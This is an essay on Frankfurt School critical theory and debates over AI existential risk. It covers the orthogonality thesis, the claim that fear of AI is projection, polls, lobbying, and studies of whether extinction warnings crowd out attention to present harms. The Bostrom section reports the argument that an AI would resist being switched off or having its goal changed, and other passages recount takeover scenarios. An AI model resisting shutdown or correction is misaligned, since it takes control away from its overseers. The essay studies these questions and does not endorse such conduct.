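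Herbert Marcuse, another member of the school, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that people in rich democracies accept domination, though hardly anyone forces them to, because the system satisfies wants that it has taught them to have. He thought they were even losing the language to object. He discusses a study of an American factory in which researchers handled workers' complaints by making them more specific. One man said that the piece rates on his job were too low. His wife was in hospital and he was worried about the doctor's bills, so the researchers restated his complaint to say that his present earnings did not cover his current obligations. This is more precise, but it turns a criticism of the factory's wages into one man's difficulty, which a manager can resolve without raising anyone else's pay.

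Marcuse's theory depends on distinguishing true needs from false ones, but he had trouble saying who should do this. He held that people must ultimately decide for themselves, but only once they are free enough to give an answer of their own. By his own account they are not yet that free, so nobody can decide.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent's intelligence, high or low, places almost no limit on what its final goal might be. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because the two can vary independently, like positions along perpendicular axes. A superintelligence might, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may have no room for a complicated goal, or an intelligent system that urgently wants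 to be stupid and so might not remain intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means, which is almost exactly what Horkheimer called subjective reason. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, suggests "instrumental rationality" as a better term. Bostrom compares his view with that of David Hume, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. The likeness to Horkheimer's idea does not show that Bostrom borrowed from the Frankfurt School.

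Horkheimer and Bostrom both argue that skill at finding means does not supply good ends, but they differ on what else reason might include. Horkheimer thinks reason once included judgment about ends, and that modern people have lost this part of it. Bostrom leaves the question open. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, even if he lacks some sensitivity to "objective reason". Horkheimer could accept this, but he would add that such a planner has only a fragment of reason. Bostrom's point is that this fragment could be enough to make a machine very powerful.

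Some philosophers doubt that intelligence and goals are so independent. *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, then many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Parfit and Peter Singer both hope that skill in reasoning may lead to moral insight. Bostrom answers that a system might plan superbly yet lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral truths. His thesis requires only that such a machine is possible, and leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. But it means we can't assume that a sufficiently clever machine would be good.

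Horkheimer and Bostrom also reach similar conclusions about self-preservation by different routes. Horkheimer says that when subjective reason considers ends at all, it judges them by whether they help a person or a community to survive. Bostrom argues that even an AI that doesn't care about its own survival would usually protect itself, because an AI whose goal is to count sand can't do so once switched off. It would resist attempts to change its goal for the same reason.

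Horkheimer and Bostrom differ over who is doing the reasoning. Horkheimer describes societies of people, who still have consciences and can be ashamed of what they are doing. A colleague could have appealed to Zucker's conscience, but Bostrom's sand-counting AI may have no conscience to appeal to.

The Frankfurt School and Bostrom also fear different harms. On Odysseus's ship someone gives the orders, and the rowers stay alive because the ship needs them. If an AI built to count sand destroyed humanity, it would do so by accident, and its owners would die with everyone else. An AI that obeyed a dictator perfectly would pass a narrow technical test of alignment, yet it would be the Frankfurt School's worst case. Horkheimer wants a society that can reason about its purposes again. Solving Bostrom's problem requires giving a machine a goal that people can live with, which he warns may not be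 easy in practice. Overthrowing the dictator would not make the sand-counting AI safe, and a method for giving machines any goal would be very useful to a dictator.

### An objection to alignment research

Anyone who accepts Horkheimer's argument has a reason to distrust alignment research even when it succeeds. An optimizer given the right goal would still reason instrumentally, treating friendship or justice as one more quantity to increase. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) makes a similar objection, although it starts from Martin Heidegger, whom Adorno fiercely criticized. It argues that values have no common measure, and that people who encode them as targets misunderstand them by turning them into "resources to be maximized".

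Marcuse's factory suggests a more practical version of the argument. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of individual answers. A nurse can mark an answer as rude or unhelpful, but the rating form gives her no place to object to the hospital replacing nurses with a chatbot. The company learns only which of two pieces of text she prefers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) relates such limits to money. It notes that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning and quotes the complaint that financial incentives often turn alignment work into disguised product development.

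The usual reply goes back to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In a passage that *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes in part, Wiener warned that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. This holds whatever one thinks of modern reason, because a powerful optimizer will pursue some goal if somebody builds it, and everyone has an interest in that goal being tolerable. A follower of Horkheimer may say that nobody should build it. That is a serious position, but it gives no reason to leave the goal to chance if somebody builds it anyway.

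*The Metaphysics We Train* tries to avoid the problem by treating AI as a tool like a hammer or a calculator, which engineers adjust until it reliably serves the person responsible for it. This approach works less well for a program that spends hours writing and running code before anyone looks at the result than for a calculator, which does nothing until someone presses a key. Making a machine reliably serve somebody is also alignment in the basic sense, so the paper only renames the problem. Alignment researchers would recognize the remedies it recommends, such as better training data and tighter feedback.

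Some people in the field do question the ends. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* asks which of several things an AI should follow, and argues that even a machine that understood exactly what its user intended might not be aligned well enough, because people's intentions can themselves be inadequate. A narrower version of the objection still holds, which is that engineers' methods can show whether a machine follows a goal, but not which goals are acceptable or who has the right to choose them.

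### Habermas on who should choose

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant in the 1950s, thought his teachers' argument undermined itself. If all modern reason is a tool of domination, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and its readers have no grounds for believing it. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he traced the mistake to their picture of reason as something a solitary person uses on objects. He argued that people also use reason to assess each other's claims when they talk to reach an understanding.

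Habermas gives the example of a professor who asks a student in a seminar to fetch a glass of water. The student can object that the tap is too far away to get back in time, which disputes a fact. He can object that he is not the professor's servant, which disputes the professor's right to ask. Or he can say that the professor only wants to embarrass him, which disputes the professor's sincerity. Each objection calls for reasons in reply. Habermas called the ability to justify claims to one another communicative reason. It lets him answer both Weber and Horkheimer that people can reason about ends without finding them in the order of the universe, because they can test those ends in argument with the people affected.

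Habermas thought that modern societies could not do without the economy and the state administration, which he called the system. Both settle many matters without discussion. A shopper pays for a loaf without having to convince the baker that she deserves it, and officials have the authority to decide who must pay which tax. He contrasted the system with the lifeworld, the shared understandings on which families, friendships, schools and public debate depend. He thought the harm begins when money and power take over activities that work only if people talk to each other, and he called this the colonization of the lifeworld. For the same reason, he rejected Marcuse's hope that a free society might develop an entirely different kind of technology. He replied that every society needs technical reasoning, and that the danger lies in using it to settle questions that citizens ought to discuss.

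This improves on simply comparing markets to misaligned AI, because it suggests where indifference is harmful. Indifference is harmless in the car-parts shop, but not in Facebook's points system, which arranged friendship and political argument in a way that helped sell advertising.

Habermas held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a fair and open discussion. For AI, this implies that neither a company nor its engineers should choose a powerful system's ends alone, and that averaging people's existing preferences is not enough either. If a program decides who receives a donated heart, for example, doctors can estimate how long each patient would survive, but patients and the public should also have a say in whether a younger patient comes before a sicker one.

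*The Challenge of Value Alignment* describes an alignment technique that looks a little like such a discussion. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful information. But an agent that aims to win over a judge is engaged in what Habermas called strategic action, as opposed to talk that aims at understanding. The procedure may help a judge find out what an action would do, but it does not let the people it affects decide whether they want it.

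Habermas's standard is hard to meet. A superintelligence would affect everyone alive and everyone born later, and the unborn cannot take part in any discussion. A company training a system this year has to give it goals before the world has agreed on any. Agreement would not solve Bostrom's problem either, because a goal everyone accepts can still go wrong when somebody turns it into a number. Facebook's users might have voted unanimously for "meaningful social interactions" and still got a formula that rewarded angry arguments.

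## Whether fear of AI is projection or self-interest

Bostrom's argument about the sand-counting AI contains no facts about executives, so nobody can refute it by describing their characters. The projection claim concerns the people who hold the fear. It explains why they came to believe in a dangerous superintelligence, and many listeners take the explanation as a reason to stop worrying. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

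1. Technology leaders behave ruthlessly.
2. They imagine that a superintelligence would behave the same way.
3. This likeness explains why they believe in the danger.
4. So the belief lacks support.

### Ruthless people and ruthless machines

The first premise is true of some technology leaders. Chiang names Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and American courts found that Gates's Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly.

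The second premise is only partly true. Musk's strawberry picker grows like a start-up, but a start-up needs living customers and the picker doesn't. Other leaders fear something different. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Wang is worried about a gap in ability, which would matter even if the AI were not especially ruthless. Executives also imagine superintelligence curing diseases and ending poverty. If they are projecting their hopes as well as their vices, it is hard to say what the theory rules out.

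If the third premise were true, the most ruthless leaders should be the most afraid, and people outside the industry should be much calmer. But Chiang himself noted that Mark Zuckerberg, whose Facebook was one of his examples of ruthlessness, was not worried. In early 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 2,177 Americans whether they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all respondents. There is no sign in these figures of a fear peculiar to the industry, but they are a weak test, because the question wasn't specifically about AI and most technology workers are not tycoons.

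### Alexander's reply

In his reply to Chiang, published on Slate Star Codex in January 2018, Scott Alexander agrees that corporations resemble future superintelligences. He sees both as "non-human optimizers", processes that push relentlessly towards one result, as evolution does towards reproductive fitness and politics towards electability. He objects to using the resemblance as evidence that AI is safe. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but that isn't evidence about whether black holes exist.

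He thinks the case of AI is worse, because the likeness rests on a shared mechanism. Stars are the best proof that fusion works, so it would be absurd to call them the real fusion plants and conclude that nobody will ever get power from fusion. Similarly, a company that ignores what its staff know about human needs is slight evidence that an AI could ignore such knowledge too. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely companies resemble the AI people fear. Facebook's feed resembled it only partly, but even a poor match would not show that AI is safe.

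Alexander then turns to Chiang's diagnosis of projection in Silicon Valley as a whole. As a psychiatrist, Alexander avoids diagnosing projection in patients he doesn't know well, because amateurs use it to explain away real troubles. In his example, a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, and a friend decides that she unconsciously hates them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them.

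Sounding plausible doesn't support the diagnosis of projection, because people can find resemblances anywhere. Alexander invents several examples to show this. In one, Watson and Crick imagined a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely as a pair. In another, the physicists of the Manhattan Project became obsessed with chain reactions because they were caught up in one event setting off another.

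These parodies are funny but slightly unfair. Chemists can check the structure of DNA, whereas nobody in 2018 could observe a superintelligence. When people have to rely on argument and imagination, their temperament can more easily distort what they believe. A reader called Not A Random Name also pointed out that defeating Chiang's argument doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Alexander hadn't tried to show this in the post, though he linked to an earlier one that did. His readers supplied some of the missing argument. MrBubu, for example, said that Chiang's harmless mathematician might want the atoms in your body as extra brain, so that it could prove better theorems.

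Several readers thought that Alexander had mistaken an argument about capitalism for one about AI. danielsodash said that Chiang used Musk's fears to examine capitalism and took a neutral, perhaps complacent, view of AI. yodelyak thought that Chiang was describing part of the AI problem, because companies that care about little except money are the most likely to build a runaway AI. If these readers are right, the fusion argument misses Chiang's main point, which needs no conclusion about AI, but it still applies to anyone who uses the likeness between capitalism and AI to dismiss the danger. The readers' objection also doesn't support the claim that fear of AI is projection, which needs its own evidence because it is about why people believe something.

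### Who had the idea first

Alexander's other argument is that the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. He compares dismissing the theory because Silicon Valley also believes it to dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities campaign about it and Hollywood has a record of sexual harassment.

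Although the fear of AI did not originate in Silicon Valley, people in Silicon Valley funded some of the thinkers who developed it. Yudkowsky founded his research institute in 2000 with backing from internet entrepreneurs, and the investor Peter Thiel later became one of its main donors.

The fear is much older than Alexander suggests, which helps his case. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said thinking machines would soon outstrip us and we should expect them to take control at some stage. He was alluding to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel in which a society destroys its machines for fear of what they might become. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first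 such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Norbert Wiener, who warned that we should be sure to put the right purpose into a machine, fits the projection claim even less well, because he can hardly have been projecting a love of profit that he didn't have. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he predicted that automation would devalue ordinary human labour, and he wanted "a society based on human values other than buying or selling". The next year he wrote to warn the head of the American car workers' union about automatic factories. He also described organizations that use people as cogs as a kind of machine, nearly seventy years before Chiang and Stross did, and he feared these organizations as well as automatic machines.

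A defender of the projection claim could reply that all three men did military work, and that war is ruthless too. But projection would then apply to almost anyone who has lived in an industrial society, including critics of capitalism, so it could no longer explain why some of these people fear AI and others don't.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives you no reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, even if it is, because it would show the same temperature in a freezer. Debunking arguments in philosophy apply this reasoning to beliefs. Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, analyses them as having two premises. The first identifies what caused the belief, and the second is that this cause does not track the truth. A simple test of the second is whether people would hold the belief even if it were false. If they would, its cause gives it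 no support, though it may still be true.

An argument that gives only the first premise commits the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists accept the ring because later experiments supported it, and they would have dropped it if those experiments had contradicted it.

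To debunk the fear of AI, a critic must show that technology leaders would fear superintelligence even if it were perfectly safe, which could be true of some of them. The critic must also show that nobody has better grounds for the fear. The projection claim doesn't show this, because Turing, Good and Bostrom published arguments that anyone can read and check for mistakes. At most, the claim is a reason not to take Musk's word that AI is dangerous.

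Projection could still explain which scenarios become popular. In the best-known story, a single machine grows exponentially, beats every rival and ends up with everything, a pattern familiar to people who invest in start-ups. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) introduces Chiang's essay with the political theorist Fredric Jameson's remark that people now find it harder to imagine the end of capitalism than the end of the world. People whose imaginations are limited in this way may overlook slower or less dramatic ways of losing control. That would be a reason to consider the neglected scenarios too, some of which may be just as dangerous.

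Many founders of AI companies also believe that superintelligence is so dangerous that careful people like themselves should build it first. A debunking argument works much better against this belief, because ambitious people would want to hold it whether or not it was true. Doubting it removes an excuse for building superintelligence, but gives no reason to think the technology is less dangerous.

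### Doom as marketing

Projection is supposed to be unconscious, but a more cynical theory is that AI leaders deliberately warn that their products might end the world as a way of boasting about the products' power. Only a minority of Americans seem to accept this. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% called the warnings marketing.

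The theory has some basis. Companies risk little by issuing warnings until somebody acts on them, and the warnings don't appear to scare investors. In the week of the poll, when Sam Altman of OpenAI was among those calling for slower development, The Express Tribune also carried a report that his company was considering a $1.2 trillion funding round.

But companies with dangerous products usually play down the danger, as Purdue did with OxyContin. And if the warnings are meant to promote AI, they have not won over the public. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. However, investors and business customers may matter more to the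 companies than the public does.

The timing also counts against the theory. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. And many of the people who give these warnings have little to sell. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio as prominent examples. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Giella reports that a former Anthropic employee wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Marketing could explain some of what chief executives say, but it poorly explains warnings from people who have left their companies.

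### Which rules the companies wanted

Some people also suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. Large companies can more easily afford safety tests and lawyers, and in May 2023 Altman did ask the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. However, a rule can be good, and the concern behind it justified, even if some of its supporters want it for selfish reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle calls alliances of selfish and principled supporters "bootleggers and Baptists", because the closing of liquor stores on Sundays was favoured both by Baptists, who objected to drink, and by bootleggers, who wanted the trade.

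The companies' responses to California's SB 1047 are evidence of what they wanted. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024. It covered mainly models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and they could have been taken to court if they broke the rules and a catastrophe followed. These rules would have burdened the leading companies more than start-ups, though investors argued that they would also hurt people who build on freely released models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic pressed for amendments that weakened it, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, who owned an AI company himself, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that it judged models by their size and cost when smaller ones could be just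 as dangerous.

In 2025 OpenAI moved further from Altman's earlier request. It asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws, and Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before models are released would be disastrous. California passed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it already followed most of these practices. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying if they had signed certain federal or European agreements. That summer OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026. By May, groups tied to AI and cryptocurrency were spending millions on close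 races, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), which reproduces a Politico report.

Most of the large companies fought the rules that were proposed, which is strong evidence against the idea that the whole industry talked about doom to get itself regulated. Their record fits better with a simpler kind of self-interest, in which a company warns about AI in general but resists any particular law that would restrict it. The original suspicion fits Anthropic best, because it supported rules it could easily meet. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law does little to keep small rivals out.

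The companies' position changed again in September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted for fear of losing ground to China. A slowdown that binds everyone would also protect the lead of whoever is ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were meanwhile working to create a standards body, and people who distrust them have good reason to ask who will write its standards. That concern supports having independent regulators rather than no regulators.

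### Whether the fear belongs to an elite

Fear of superintelligence is common among people who have never run a technology company, which suggests that it doesn't come from running one. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called this outcome almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. That combined share was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. The London firm Public First conducted the poll online among 2,064 adults between September 13 and 15, 2026.

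A Quinnipiac University poll two weeks later found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Distrust of AI company leaders was so widespread that most of these people must share it, so they are not simply deferring to those leaders. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. This partly supports Chiang's remark that most fears of AI are really about something else, although people who misuse AI include terrorists as well as companies. Some fears fit his account exactly. For example, a Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night, doing his job.

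Opinion has also shifted in a direction that the projection claim would not predict. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Liberals are not the group most attached to unchecked capitalism. Party loyalty may explain some of the change, since Trump has dismissed the danger.

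These beliefs may not be held very firmly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports an early summer poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some may have felt they could do nothing about it, and others may have given a dramatic answer without thinking much. The public also learned about the danger from films, news reports and the executives themselves, so its agreement shows that the fear is widespread but adds little evidence that it is justified.

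### What AI researchers think

AI researchers know more about the technology than most people, and most of them don't run companies. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority gave much higher figures.

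Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. People who worry about extinction might also have been more likely to reply, and this kind of self-selection can affect results a great deal. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the audience had chosen to come, the average estimate was 50.5% before anyone spoke.

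AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers these criticisms in its *FAQ*. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers, mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, and paid people to reply. About 15% did. Among those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was still 5%, so committed worriers did not produce the result. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that many of the estimates were quick guesses. In the 2025 expert survey, those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

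In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked a larger group of 4,260 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and let them answer in their own words (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, and only 3% named existential risk. 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O’Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the focus on extinction, and object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

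The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, which is very high for the end of humanity, and still worry more about the fake videos she sees every week. The second survey had a lower response rate because the researchers invited nearly 100,000 people, and both surveys predate the AI agents that alarmed the public in 2026.

Some answers to the open question sound a lot like Chiang. One researcher was not worried about rogue superintelligence, but about how "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would use much stupider AI. But only 3.9% of the answers mentioned concentration of power, so that worry was about as rare among researchers as the fear of extinction.

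## Whether attention to AI risk crowds out other concerns

The displacement claim is about the effects of warnings, so it could be true even if everyone who warns about extinction is sincere. Testing it requires some idea of what people would otherwise have read or discussed. A story about extinction displaces criticism of capitalism if an editor runs it instead of a story about warehouse wages, but not if she runs it instead of a phone review.

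### The complaints of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI. At the end of May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within days, critics complained that such warnings distracted from other concerns.

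Of the well-known complaints that attention to AI risk crowds out other concerns, Meredith Whittaker's comes closest to a criticism of capitalism. Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said people were using "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to "hijack attention". In an interview that Malay Mail (2023) published that June, she pointed to harms researchers had already documented, such as racial bias in facial recognition. She also said that a handful of companies arguably had more power than many nation states, and that the public was ceding decisions about its future to them.

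Many scientists came across the argument in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial Nature published the same month. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to compete over AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that the image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Neither effect depends on attention being scarce; a parliament could, for example, spend twice as many hours on AI as before and still hear only from executives.

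Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, made a more limited complaint in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*. She objected to people minimizing existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She said she did not oppose preventing the creation of deadly AI.

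Executives used the argument too. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, said it was absurd to spend all our time debating extinction. Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's relations with governments, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Clegg was not asking for more criticism of Meta, so a person can object that AI risk distracts from present harms without meaning that it distracts from criticism of capitalism.

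### Finite attention and finite worry

The simplest reason to expect crowding out is that newspapers have limited space, foundations have limited money, and legislatures sit for a limited number of days. The psychologist Elke Weber suggested that people also have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply this idea to AI. They compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, which people care about far more than they care about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Films such as *Terminator* have made superintelligence an exciting threat, and Agar and Vilaça fear that people will therefore worry too little about climate change, though they argue for this effect without measuring it.

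The rival hypothesis, which psychologists call affect generalization, predicts that alarm about one threat makes people feel more vulnerable in general, and so more worried about other threats. Someone who reads that a company cannot control its chatbot may then be more likely to believe that the same company misuses her data.

The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers compare the two hypotheses because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change as serious as before, and on the fourth the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more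 than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months after.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. The researchers, who included Weber herself, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

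In *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) report that residents of Nanjing saw air pollution as less of a risk in 2022 than in 2018–19. The air had become cleaner by then, but residents' lower exposure did not statistically explain the change. Still, comparing two surveys three years apart cannot rule out every other cause.

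The difference between attention and worry matters for AI because most of the 2023 complaints were about attention. Newspapers and parliaments may spend less time on powerful companies while people remain just as worried about them.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim directly in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it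 harder to select a flattering result afterwards.

The first experiment, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they therefore asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK one question about how likely each outcome was within ten years and another about how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they put all three questions to another 4,800 Americans.

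As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

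| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May 2024 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| June 2024 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

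Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the one from February is statistically clear. The seventh, from May, is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms. It is larger than any of the increases and is the only result that supports the displacement claim, but it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment did not reproduce the fall, and it deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, whereas each participant in May rated only one of each kind. However, June was not an exact repeat of May, because everyone in June lived in the United States, while half the participants in May lived in the UK.

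In every group of the June experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and reading a few alarming headlines did not change that order. But participants rated each danger separately and could give all of them the highest score, whereas campaigners have to divide limited time among causes. The experiments also tested a single exposure to five headlines, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that talking about long-term risks does not necessarily make people less alert to present ones.

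### Laws, grants and news coverage

An analysis posted online in late 2023 looked for signs of displacement among the public and among people who make decisions that survey respondents don't, such as which bills a committee hears or which charities a foundation supports. Its author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics, but looked for evidence because both sides were making confident claims without any.

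The main policy evidence against crowding out was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights that year. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions about risk concerned matters related to extinction. The organizers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation, but the analyst still counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out.

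Funding for work on AI's present harms does not appear to have fallen either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August grant may reflect priorities from before the warnings.

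The analyst also used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations and searches about copyright fell by the same amount. These are modest effects, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Most of the other estimates could not be distinguished from zero, though searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, rose by 0.4 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1.

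These figures depend on a simple causal model, which assumes that general interest in AI drives searches about both existential risk and the other topics, and that the other influences on these searches are unrelated to each other. A single Senate hearing could violate this assumption by prompting people to look up both extinction and Buolamwini. The analyst said that the model was not accurate and that each kind of evidence was weak on its own. The estimates are also hard to interpret. For example, searches about copyright rose strongly after the spring of 2023, even though the model estimated that existential risk had a negative effect on them.

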